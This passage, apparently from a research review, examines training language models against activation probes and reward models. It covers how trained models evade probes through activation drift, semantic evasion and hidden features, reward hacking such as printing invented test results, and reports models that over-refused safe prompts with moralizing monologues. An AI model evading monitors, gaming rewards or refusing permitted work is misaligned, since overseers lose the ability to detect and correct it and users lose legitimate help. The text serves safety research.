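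3. The probe reads the snapshot's activations and returns a score.
4. The trainer puts the score into the reward and updates only the current model.

Both the probe and the network it reads stay fixed. If the probe is frozen but the model keeps changing, harmful activations can move across the probe's boundary, as they did in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

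### A score that depends only on the text

z_start(y) is the probe's score when the snapshot processes the rollout y. This score doesn't depend on θ, the weights being trained, so ∇z_start(y) = 0 and the penalty can change only which texts the model tends to write. An ordinary reward penalty doesn't use the gradient through the probe either, but it scores the current model's activations, which change from one update to the next, so the same text can score lower later. With a snapshot, a given text scores the same at step 400 as at step 1. In the earlier rotation example, the snapshot's activation would stay at (3, 4) and the score at 3.

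Reinforcement learning can change a model's activations in ways that lower a probe's score. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) took a model trained to evade a probe and copied its activations into the original model, one layer at a time. The probe's score fell most when the copied activations came from the early layers or from layers near the one the probe read. A frozen copy of the model from before this training contains none of these changes.

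Probing a frozen copy does not prevent semantic evasion. The first hacks to spread in Wong and colleagues' penalized runs already evaded the probe when it read the starting model, so a probe on a frozen copy would probably have missed them too. Such a probe is in effect a text classifier, like a judge, because it no longer reads the activations of the model that wrote the text.

Reading a frozen copy also prevents drift in the trained model's activations from affecting the reward, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the drift itself. Fel and colleagues compared two ways of scoring harmfulness while training Mistral-7B and a Llama model with its refusals removed. One read the current model and refitted its direction after every update, and the other read a frozen copy of the starting model. They then applied the original probe to the trained models. Its AUROC was 0.84 on Mistral and 0.85 on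 Llama under both methods, compared with 0.64 and 0.52 when training differentiated through a probe. In these short runs, with one seed each, the probe kept more of its signal when training did not differentiate through a probe, and reading a frozen copy instead of the current model made no measurable difference.

### Training Gemma to correct its own claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy of the model to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web search to check almost five million claims from Gemma's long answers, and the researchers used the resulting labels to fit two monitoring probes. One finds factual claims and the other estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a prompt to maintain, correct or retract the claim.

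Two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions, supplied the reward. During training, they read the starting model's activations on each response. Training lasted 360 steps, with 32 responses to each flagged claim.

The probe score was only part of the reward. The starting model also acted as a judge of legibility and substance:

- An illegible or badly formatted response earned −0.2.
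- A vague response, one that mentioned the correction exercise, or one that kept the claim earned 0.
- An acceptable correction earned the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. If it was not specific enough, the limit was 0.65.
- An acceptable retraction earned 65% of its score, after an adjustment that steered retractions toward 40% of responses.

These rules stop the model from earning reward with gibberish that scores well on a probe, but the model can still write a fluent, specific and false correction that the probe misclassifies.

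The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it picked the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in ordinary answers | 10 |
| Inserted corrections make the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve flagged claims | 13 |

Only the first row describes the trained model without the added probes and prompts. That model made about 15.8 false claims per answer, down from 17.5, while the total number of claims barely changed. Adding the same probes and prompts to the untrained model already reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so much of the headline reduction comes from detecting false claims and prompting the model to reconsider them.

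### Why evasion may have been unattractive

Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behavior was easier than evading the probe, but acknowledge that more training could change this. Their data support the conclusion that the intended behavior was easier to learn. Before training, Gemini judged 69% of Gemma's retractions of false claims correct, but only 15% of its corrections successful. Retracting a claim only requires the model to identify what it is unsure about, while correcting it also requires the right answer.

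The model first learned to retract hallucinations, which was easier than fixing them. In the first 60 steps, the share of detected hallucinations that it correctly retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share it fixed fell from 4% to 3%. The adjustment to retraction rewards then pushed it toward corrections, and by step 360 it fixed 17% and correctly retracted 36%. Honest responses that scored well were therefore common from early on, so training could reinforce them without the model finding text that fooled the probe.

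Hallucinating also earned no separate reward in Gemma's training, where a false correction could earn a high reward only if the probe misclassified it. In the coding task, by contrast, the model gains from any successful hack that the detector misses. The Gemma experiment is therefore weak evidence that reading a frozen copy would still work when the task reward favors the unwanted behavior.

Training made the model worse at keeping true claims that the monitoring probes flagged by mistake. The starting model kept 37% of them, but the trained model kept almost none. The reward rules caused this, whichever copy of the model the probes read, because keeping a claim always earned 0. The harm was limited because the probes raised only about one false alarm per answer, and the 58% figure already counts true claims lost this way.

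### Running the probes on the trained model

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. For each flagged claim, they sampled 32 responses, took the most common action, and used the matching probe to choose the best response of that type. With the trained model's activations, the system fixed 22.9% of detected hallucinations and correctly retracted 32.4%, compared with 22.7% and 32.7% with the starting model's. The main text describes a test on one seed, but the full results list three, and no rate differed by more than 0.7 percentage points between the two sets of activations on any seed.

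This means the snapshot can be discarded after training, which halves the memory needed in use. However, the test is not very sensitive to drift. A single response with no selection already resolved 52% of detected hallucinations, compared with 55% for the best of 32, so a damaged probe could have gone unnoticed. The test also checks only how the probe ranks responses, not whether a fixed threshold still works. There was no comparison run in which the probes read the current model during training, so the snapshot may have prevented drift, or little may have occurred anyway.

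The monitoring probes, whose scores never entered the reward, had a precision of 85% and a recall (true positive rate) of 56% on the trained model. The published counts imply that the same probes' recall was already only 62% on the starting model's false claims. On the trained model, recall was 61% when the corrections were left out of its answers and fell to 56% only when they were inserted, perhaps because the remaining false claims were harder to detect.

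### The pressure moves to the text

A model trained against a frozen copy can still learn to produce text that scores well for the wrong reasons. In the harmfulness experiments, training with reward from a frozen copy reduced Mistral's harmfulness score on StrongREJECT from 0.70 to 0.01. At that checkpoint, the model answered 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, down from 98%.

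Fel and colleagues then trained for longer, to 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral and 0.86 for Llama. But answers to harmful prompts had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of moralizing monologues or strings of refusal phrases. Mistral answered only 40% of the safe prompts, and Llama only 58%. The text really was harmless, so this wasn't semantic evasion. The models were earning a high reward with useless behavior, which neither the harm score nor the probe revealed.

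Wolf and colleagues used the same safeguard when they trained models to write practice problems. For one solver, the share of coding problems in the target difficulty range doubled from 10% to 20%. However, about 74% of the problems were about sorting order, whereas the most common topic had previously accounted for 32%. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the most common topic's share to 69%, but the share of problems in the target range fell to 17%.

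The choice of probe also affects how easily the model can exploit it. Fel and colleagues compared two kinds of probe on the frozen starting model's activations: a difference of means, which is the average activation on harmful answers minus the average on safe ones, and probes fitted to classify the answers. When they forced each answer to begin with a compliant opening, models trained with the difference of means had harmfulness scores of 0.04 and 0.02, while those trained with the classifiers scored between 0.31 and 0.44.

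### Memory and compute for a 12-billion-parameter model

We can estimate the memory and compute that a frozen copy needs for a model of Gemma's size, using the batch size and sequence length that Prasad and colleagues report. Each parameter takes 2 bytes when stored at 16 bits. Full training with the Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for the 16-bit weights and gradients, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weights, and 8 for Adam's running averages. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

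| Item | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot in memory | 12 billion × 2 bytes | 24 GB |
| Model in training | 12 billion × 16 bytes | 192 GB |
| Extra pass for one 3,500-token sequence | 2 × 12 billion × 3,500 | 84 trillion operations |
| Extra passes for one step | 32,768 sequences | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Extra passes for 360 steps | 360 steps | 9.9 × 10²⁰ operations |

The frozen copy adds an eighth to the memory used for weights and optimizer. Running the text through it takes about 690 processor-hours on processors that sustain 400 trillion operations per second. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so the extra pass, which takes about two more, adds roughly a quarter to the computation. It adds less to the running time because a model processes existing text much faster than it generates new text.

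Several shortcuts reduce the extra compute and memory. In Gemma's training, responses averaged 180 tokens, and the rest of the sequence was the same for all 32 responses to a claim. Processing that shared part once cuts the number of tokens the snapshot processes for each group of 32 from 112,000 to about 9,100. The snapshot also needs only the layers up to the last one that a probe reads, unless it also acts as a judge. If training updates a small add-on to the weights, such as a LoRA adapter, switching the add-on off gives the starting model with almost no extra memory.

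Many runs already hold the starting model in memory for the KL penalty. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this copy to compute part of its reward without using extra memory. Its trained model won 90.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general response quality, against 87.1% when the model being trained supplied the activations. One copy can serve both purposes only while the KL reference stays fixed. Prasad and colleagues replaced their reference with the current model every 192 steps, so they needed three sets of weights.

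Reading a frozen copy of the model is still far cheaper than using an external checker. Computing rewards this way for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. Reading the current model is even cheaper, and Wong and colleagues consider it the most realistic way to use probes in large training runs.

### What an old copy cannot detect

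As training continues, the rollouts become less like anything the snapshot would write, and less like the text used to fit the probe. The trainer can track this with the average over rollout tokens of

log π_now(token) − log π_start(token),

where π_now and π_start are the probabilities that the current model and the snapshot give each token. A run whose KL reference is the snapshot already computes this number. If the trainer resets the reference, as in Gemma's training, the KL penalty no longer limits the distance from the snapshot, and the trainer has to measure it separately. Wolf and colleagues warn that a fixed probe can become less reliable as the model moves away.

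A more basic problem is that the frozen copy lacks anything the model has learned since the copy was made. Suppose training teaches a model that a software library is unsafe, but gives more reward to answers that recommend it. The frozen copy hasn't learned that the library is unsafe, so it processes the recommendation as ordinary advice, and a deception probe has nothing to detect. A probe on the frozen copy would also miss an intention that leaves no trace in the text. The current model's activations might reveal either the deception or the intention.

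Fel and colleagues draw a related distinction between what a text contains and what a model relies on. An outside reader can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but finding out whether a screening model's score depends on gender requires examining that model's own computation. Similarly, once the trained model has diverged from its frozen copy, the copy's activations can show what a text contains but not what the trained model relies on.

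A trainer can reduce this blind spot by using the frozen copy's score in the reward and running the same probe on the current model only for monitoring. Rollouts where the two scores differ widely are worth labeling, because the difference alone doesn't show which score is right.

The frozen reader can also be a different model. In Fel and colleagues' arithmetic game, a frozen 35-billion-parameter model scored the rollouts of a 9-billion-parameter one. In a related test, the resulting models solved 71% of chess puzzles honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for models scored on their own activations. The reader was both frozen and larger, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. At 16 bits per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter reader takes about 70 GB of memory.

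### When to take a newer snapshot

Recent rollouts are more typical for a newer snapshot, which also contains more of what the model has learned. None of these experiments replaced one frozen copy with a newer one partway through training. The nearest comparison is Fel and colleagues' method of reading the current model's activations and refitting the detector after every update, which amounts to taking a new snapshot each time. Over 50 updates, it worked about as well as the frozen copy.

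Renewal also brings in whatever drift has built up. If the model has already learned to hack, the new copy may no longer represent the hack as deceptive, which is how the imitation account explains the drift in the coding runs. A deception probe that reads such a copy could be less sensitive to the very behavior it is there to catch. The best time to renew is therefore before hacking spreads. The trainer usually can't tell when that is, so each new copy needs a test before it supplies rewards:

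1. Run stored hacks and honest rollouts through both copies and score them with the existing probe.
2. If the ranking holds but the scores have shifted, reset the threshold. If the AUROC has fallen, keep the old copy in use until a refitted probe works on the new one.
3. Score recent rollouts through both copies, and label a sample of those on which they disagree.

The stored hacks can't show whether the new copy recognizes a new form of the hack, so the third step needs fresh labels. Even after a successful test, the same text may earn a different reward from one training step to the next, so a change in the alarm rate at the switch isn't evidence that the model's behavior changed. Storing the old copy takes 24 GB of disk space and lets the trainer keep measuring drift from the original starting point.

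## Refitting a probe as the model changes

Instead of reading a frozen copy, a trainer can have the probe read the current model and refit it as the activations move. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The current model writes completions for a batch of prompts.
2. The probe scores the activations behind those completions.
3. The trainer updates the model to lower the scores, with a KL penalty to limit other changes.
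4. The updated model processes a stored set of labeled examples, which gives new activations for each one.
5. The trainer refits the probe on the new activations, using the old labels.

The old labels stay valid because the stored texts don't change.

Some tasks also supply new labels in every round. *ActProbe* (2026) describes a detector that flags robot attempts about to fail. During reinforcement learning, the researchers refitted it from scratch after every update, labeling each finished attempt by whether the robot had completed the task. They also reset the alarm threshold each time, to just above the 95th percentile of scores from successful attempts.

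### Three ways to handle the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen probes with two kinds of refitted probes. In the frozen runs, the researchers kept the probe's weights fixed while the model trained. In the continuously updated runs, they resumed fitting the probe from its current weights after every model update. In the retrained runs, they fitted a new probe from scratch after every update.

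The main experiments tried to make two models less harmful. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never learned to refuse. The other was Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, which removes the direction in a model's activations that triggers refusals. Both complied with most harmful requests, so harmful answers were common from the first step.

The researchers fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign completions from BeaverTails, a public dataset with safety labels, and gave every token the label of its completion. To train the models, they used separate prompts, eight harmful and eight benign per step, and limited each answer to 256 tokens. A run lasted at most 50 steps and so produced at most 800 answers, about as many as Wong and colleagues' coding runs produced in three steps.

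The loss for the model was

(average over answer tokens of max(0, 1 + z)) + β · KL,

where z is the probe's score at layer 19 and a positive score means harmful. A token adds nothing to the loss once its score is −1 or lower. The researchers differentiated through the probe. The KL term, with β set to 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama, compared the model with its starting version on a pool of 1,000 ordinary instruction-following exchanges. Because the pool contained no harmful requests, this term protected the model's general abilities without directly discouraging changes to its harmful answers.

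Besides single linear probes, the researchers tried sets of 16 probes on the same layer and counted a token as harmful if any of the 16 fired. In the non-linear version, the activations first passed through a small learned encoder.

### How the loss reaches zero while the harm continues

The frozen probes failed because training moved all the activations in the same direction. The table illustrates this with invented scores for a typical harmful text and a typical benign one.

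| Stage | Score on harmful text | Score on benign text | Loss on harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +2 | −2 | 3 |
| After training lowers every score by 3 | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| After refitting the probe | +2 | −2 | 3 |

The model has moved its activations for both harmful and benign text to the side of the boundary that the probe treats as safe, and it can still write the same answers. When the trainer refits the probe, the boundary moves back between the two groups and the loss returns.

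In the runs with a frozen probe, the average scores of harmful and benign completions fell together until the probe flagged no harmful ones. New probes could still separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. Lowering the threshold could probably have made the frozen probe flag harmful completions again, but it probably would not have restored the training signal for long, because the next updates could have shifted the scores again.

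A refitted probe also adjusts when training rotates the activations, as in the earlier two-number example, so training has to lower the loss in some other way. The model can learn to write answers that resemble the benign examples, which is the intended result, but text unlike either group may also fall on the benign side of the boundary. Critics of refitting fear that the model could instead learn to process harmful and benign text so similarly that no linear probe can separate them.

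### Harmfulness after refitting

The researchers tested the trained models on 40 requests from ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful prompts. The table shows the average StrongREJECT scores, where lower scores mean less harmful responses.

| Model and training probe | Before training | Frozen | Continuously updated | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
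| Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 non-linear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Refitting made a large difference in every row. Whether to keep the old weights mattered less, and on Llama the better choice depended on the type of probe. Each score comes from only 40 prompts, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

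Continuous updating did have an advantage when the researchers applied abliteration to the finished models. The harmfulness scores of the continuously updated models changed by −0.03 to +0.07, while those of three of the four retrained models rose by 0.18 to 0.22. Abliteration raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has conventional safety training, from 0.09 to 0.76.

The gains also held up better than those from DPO when the researchers forced each answer to begin with a compliant phrase. On Mistral, DPO with 750 preference pairs reduced the score on plain requests to 0.15, but the forced opening raised it to 0.66. With a continuously updated linear probe, the score under the forced opening was 0.03. On Llama, however, DPO did best against prompts with an optimized string of extra tokens.

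The researchers selected the checkpoints behind these scores by the models' behavior. They considered only steps that kept at least 95% of the starting model's average score on three general tests, and chose the one with the lowest harmfulness on 100 other prompts. They also stopped runs early when the average test score fell below 80%. A trainer who had only the probe's score could not choose a checkpoint this way.

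### What a 90-degree turn means

Over the run, the updated and retrained probes rotated by up to 90 degrees from their starting direction. At 90 degrees, the new weights have no component along the old ones, which suggests that the model had completely changed how it represented harmfulness.

A large angle between two probes is weak evidence that the model's representation has turned, especially if each probe starts from new weights. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and many different directions separate the same two groups almost equally well. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, by Wehner and Fritz, reports an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees, between ten probes fitted to the same unchanged model on different samples of 500 responses. The frozen probe's falling scores are better evidence of movement because that probe stayed the same.

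### Honesty under pressure

The researchers applied the same method to honesty in Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers. They fitted probes at 16 layers on examples of models instructed to deceive, then trained the model for up to 30 steps. The test used 100 prompts from MASK and counted an answer as dishonest if it contradicted the answer the model gives when asked plainly.

The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with sets of 16 non-linear probes, and to 0.75 with sets of 16 linear probes. When one test prompt demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the starting model invented stories about whistleblowers and suppressed records, while a trained model objected that the dinosaur was real.

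The smallest gain, 16 points on 100 prompts, is a little over two standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on these same prompts, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. All the honesty results use continuously updated probes, so they don't show whether frozen probes would have failed.

The improvement extended to prompts where the probes were mediocre. A new linear probe fitted to the starting model had an AUROC of 0.99 on examples like its training data but only 0.73 on MASK. Training against a detector can thus change behavior even in situations where that detector would detect the behavior poorly.

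### Few refusals and much broken text

The less harmful models rarely refused explicitly, doing so in at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts at the selected continuously updated checkpoints. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one Llama model said that a "bomb" is a very flavorful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for a script to mine cryptocurrency on someone else's computer, another model wrote plausible-looking code that called nonexistent functions.

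A request for a plan to post fake reviews also produced a numbered list with no text. Broken answers like this made up a large share of the output, particularly from Mistral. StrongREJECT scores them as harmless because nobody could use them, so the near-zero scores in the table partly reflect a loss of coherence on harmful topics. Answers in the honesty runs stayed coherent and relevant.

The model produces broken text because the loss rewards any activation on the benign side of the boundary and includes no example of a good refusal. A trainer could add such examples, or score the quality of the answer separately, as Prasad and colleagues did by using a judge alongside their probes.

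The safety was also easy to remove. The researchers fine-tuned four of the refitted Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. One model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and the other three also lost their safety. Llama 3 8B Instruct with its original safety training stayed at 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overwrote the small adapter that held the changes. A trainer who uses a probe in one stage of training therefore can't assume that its effect will last through the next stage.

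### The cost of refitting after every update

The first fit of a single linear probe took 5,000 steps, and each refit took 2,000. Refitting after all 50 model updates therefore adds about 100,000 steps, compared with about 250,000 for retraining from scratch each time. The sets of 16 probes took 3,000 steps for the first fit and 500 for each refit, which adds about 25,000 steps over the run.

Each fitting step takes little computation because a linear probe for either model has only 4,096 weights and an offset. Even if every step used 32 completions of 100 tokens each, all 100,000 steps together would take about as much arithmetic as running the 8-billion-parameter model on a few hundred tokens.

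Computing the new activations takes far more compute. If the 1,500 stored completions average 100 tokens, the model has to process 150,000 tokens for each refit, while a training step generates at most 4,096. Over 50 updates, the model would process 7.5 million tokens of stored text and generate at most about 205,000 tokens of new answers. Processing stored text is faster than generating new text, and the model can stop at layer 19 of 32, but refitting would still account for most of the compute in a run this small. Its share would be much smaller in a run with hundreds of long rollouts per step. The trainer can also refit less often or on fewer examples.

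Refitting also takes engineering work beyond scoring the rollouts. In the comments under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda expected the refitting setup to be very annoying to build, but another commenter disagreed.

### Refitting only at the end

It takes much less work to keep the probe frozen throughout training and fit a new one afterward. Wehner and Fritz tried this with toxicity in Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They prompted the model to reply to toxic online comments, labeled the replies with a text classifier, and fitted probes to the average activation at layer 20.

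They then used the probes to choose preference pairs for DPO. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and the probe picked the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the frozen probe's output to the loss, to test whether the model could learn from such text without becoming more toxic. The starting model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time.

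| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with labels from a text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DPO with labels from one probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DPO with labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no probe | 38% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The same, with one frozen probe in the loss | 35% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

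The last row most resembles the frozen runs on harmfulness, because the gradient passed through the probe. The probe used in training still had an AUROC of 0.94, and new probes did slightly better. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered the scores without changing their order, and that a lower threshold would therefore restore much of the accuracy. This fits the shift in the harmfulness runs. But the penalty barely changed the model's behavior. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the gap between 38% and 35% is three replies. Cycling through ten frozen probes also gave 35%.

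Wehner and Fritz conclude that fitting new probes after training usually recovers high accuracy. In the first row, however, the new probes did worse than the old held-out ones, possibly because they had too few toxic samples to learn from. If the researchers used 500 samples for each new probe, as they did at the start, only about 55 would have been toxic after this training, compared with about 115 before it. The results also come from a single random seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy.

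They suggest that DPO on a probe's labels keeps toxicity readable because the model has to distinguish replies labeled as preferred from those labeled as rejected. That is possible, but one noisy run per condition isn't enough to establish it.

### Does refitting make a model unreadable?

Nanda was more concerned about regularly refitting a probe than about keeping it frozen. With a frozen probe, the model can lower the loss easily, for example by shifting every activation, and the trainer can probably fit a new probe afterward. Retraining the probe regularly, such as every 100 steps, removes these easy solutions and seems likely to produce a model whose representations are hard to probe at all. Nanda also expected refitting to make the training more effective, but the trainer might lose the ability to audit the result.

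A commenter objected that one successful refit is no reason to expect the next to fail. The commenter argued that if a model has shifted its representations in a way that still lets a new linear probe work, it will probably shift them in a similar way again. Nanda replied that repeated refitting will eventually make the probe fail because it puts much more pressure on "the property of being probeable."

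The disagreement is partly about how risk accumulates over repeated refits. Suppose each refit carries a 1% chance that the model moves to a representation that no new probe can read, and that this is hard to reverse. The chance of having lost readability is then 39% after 50 refits and 99% after 500. But the pressure on the model to change can end, because answers that score below −1 add nothing to the loss. A run in which the behavior soon stops is therefore less risky than its number of refits suggests.

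In the harmfulness experiments, refitting the training probe did not measurably reduce how well a new linear probe could detect harmfulness. For the same model and type of training probe, the new probe's AUROC differed by at most 0.01 between the frozen, continuously updated and retrained runs. The choice of training probe mattered more. Training against 16 non-linear probes left the new probe's AUROC 0.02 to 0.04 lower than training against one linear probe. In the honesty experiments, new probes reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

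These figures come from the best layer in each model, so they could hide losses in other layers. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026), apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that a new probe still separated harmful from benign activations at every layer. The newer paper adds that some later layers became harder for probes to read in the retrained runs. This is the only sign in these experiments of the effect Nanda predicted.

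The main test also used held-out BeaverTails completions instead of the trained models' own answers. It shows that harmful text still produces distinctive activations when the trained model processes it. A probe that passes this test could still miss kinds of harmful answers that aren't in the dataset, and it may respond more to dangerous words than to harm. When one trained model answered a request about bombs with a harmless recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb," although the average score for the answer was low. The researchers take this as evidence that the concept remains detectable, but an alarm has to distinguish the recipe from real bomb-making instructions.

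A probe that is repeatedly refitted as the model changes can stop detecting information that a newly trained probe would still find. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers together with an adversary, a second network that tried to recover the writer's demographic attributes from the classifier's internal representation. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained afterward to recover the attributes from the same representations did substantially better than chance. A trainer should therefore fit a new probe from scratch before concluding that a property has disappeared.

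### When hiding is the only option

A toy experiment shows that a network can learn to evade a linear probe even when the probe is repeatedly retrained. A researcher trained a small network on an artificial task with a penalty from a probe at its second layer, and retrained the probe every two iterations so that shifting or rotating the activations would not be enough to evade it. After training, a new logistic regression probe at that layer had an AUROC of only 0.62.

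The network was still using the hidden feature. Probes at later layers could recover it almost perfectly, and the network's error on the task was about 0.007. If the network had used the feature only up to the second layer and then erased it, the lowest possible error would have been about 0.02.

The toy task was impossible without the hidden feature, so the network could satisfy the penalty only by failing the task or by hiding the feature. In the harmfulness runs, nothing in the loss rewarded harmful answers, so the models lowered it by writing something else. As Nanda points out, training tends to favor whatever is easiest to learn, so a penalty works as long as evading it is harder to learn than the alternative behavior.

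Reward hacking falls between these cases. The model has an honest alternative on problems it can solve, but only a hack earns the full reward on the others, which makes those problems closer to the toy task. Easier problems should therefore make refitting safer, although none of these experiments tested this.

The toy experiment also suggests that probing several layers makes hiding harder. Networks trained against probes at several layers were less able to hide while performing the task well than those trained against a probe at one layer. The honesty runs, which penalized 16 layers, may have benefited from this. But each layer used in the penalty leaves the trainer one fewer for an independent check.

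### Longer runs and hacks that keep paying

The evidence that refitting preserves readability comes from runs of at most 50 updates, while reinforcement learning often lasts for hundreds or thousands. If the probe were refitted every 100 steps, as in Nanda's example, the harmfulness runs would have ended before the first refit. Those runs included up to 50 refits, but training changed each model only slightly, through an adapter.

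Long training doesn't by itself make a property unreadable. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to measure information that models tracked during reinforcement learning on code. A probe fitted to the starting checkpoint lost more accuracy than probes refitted at each step. Across checkpoints spanning 2,400 steps, a probe's accuracy on held-out data showed no trend, although this was a single run. The probes were used only to measure the model, so the result doesn't show what would happen after 2,400 steps of training against a refitted probe.

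Wong and colleagues' coding runs had the opposite limitation. The hack kept earning reward for hundreds of steps, but the probes were not refitted. Refitting them on stored hacks might have corrected the drift, but probably not the semantic evasion that came first. To correct the evasion, the trainer would also have needed recent hacks with correct labels.

Frequent refitting might be safer with a reward penalty than with a loss term. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs, which refitted the direction without differentiating through it, are consistent with this, but they were short. The missing experiment would train two groups of models for a long time while the hack still earns reward, one group against a frozen probe and the other against a refitted one. If Nanda is right, new probes fitted at regular intervals would gradually get worse in the second group while the models kept hacking.

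## Refreshing a reward model and deciding how often

Refitting a probe mostly corrects for shifts in the model's activations. A reward model that reads only text doesn't depend on those activations, but it goes stale because the policy (the model in training) starts to write responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Refreshing it therefore usually requires new text and new labels.

### How a reward model goes stale

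Reward models usually train on comparisons, which are labeled pairs of responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more comparisons of the same kind don't keep a reward model from going stale. No reward model can match human judgment on every response, so training finds the best overall fit to the responses in its data. When the policy writes different responses, a different fit would be better, and training on unlimited labels for the old responses would not find it.

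Suppose that early in training, nearly all programs that print test results print real ones. A reward model can then treat printed results as a good sign and lose almost no accuracy. Once the policy learns to print invented results, the same rule rewards that hack.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers rarely train production systems in a single pass. They keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

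### The true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can train against one fixed reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for human judgment and labeled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and the researchers trained policies against them while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed

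true reward = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL.

KL is the policy's divergence from its starting version, here measured in nats and summed over the tokens in each response, not averaged. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In these experiments, α barely changed with reward model size, while β was smaller for larger reward models.

The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and falls back to zero at log d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at d = e, a KL of about 7.4, and returns to its starting value at a KL of about 55. For any α and β, the second KL is e² ≈ 7.4 times the first. A trainer who sees only the smaller reward model's score cannot tell when the true reward starts to fall.

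A KL penalty didn't raise the peak in these experiments and had the same effect as stopping early. Labeling once and using DPO doesn't avoid the problem either, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits such methods. The gold model scored general quality, though, so the constants for a detector of one behavior could be very different.

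### More labels at the start, or some held back

A larger first dataset delays the peak, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that M comparisons and a KL budget of K allow a gain of at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The labels give information only about the responses they compare, of which there are at most 2M. The best a policy can do is pick the best of those that suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of n normally distributed rewards grows like √(2 log n). The KL budget that one reward model can support therefore grows with the logarithm of its labels. Ten times as many labels add about 2.3 nats.

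In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward closely followed √log M, although log M fit nearly as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same gain, so the figure of 2.3 nats doesn't apply to it directly.

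The alternative is to spread the labels over the run. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if k reward models each cover a distance of d/k, with the same constants every time:

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain at a KL of 55 is zero with one reward model, 2.6 with two and 5.1 with four. Each doubling of the number of reward models adds the same amount but needs twice as many batches of labels. The researchers note that the formula must fail for very short intervals, and they did not test its assumptions.

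Together, the two results favor saving part of the label budget for later. The first batch still has to be large enough to be useful, because in the 2022 experiments, reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

### Pooling old labels and restarting the policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refreshing a reward model repeatedly. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts from the latest policy, fitted a new reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 steps.

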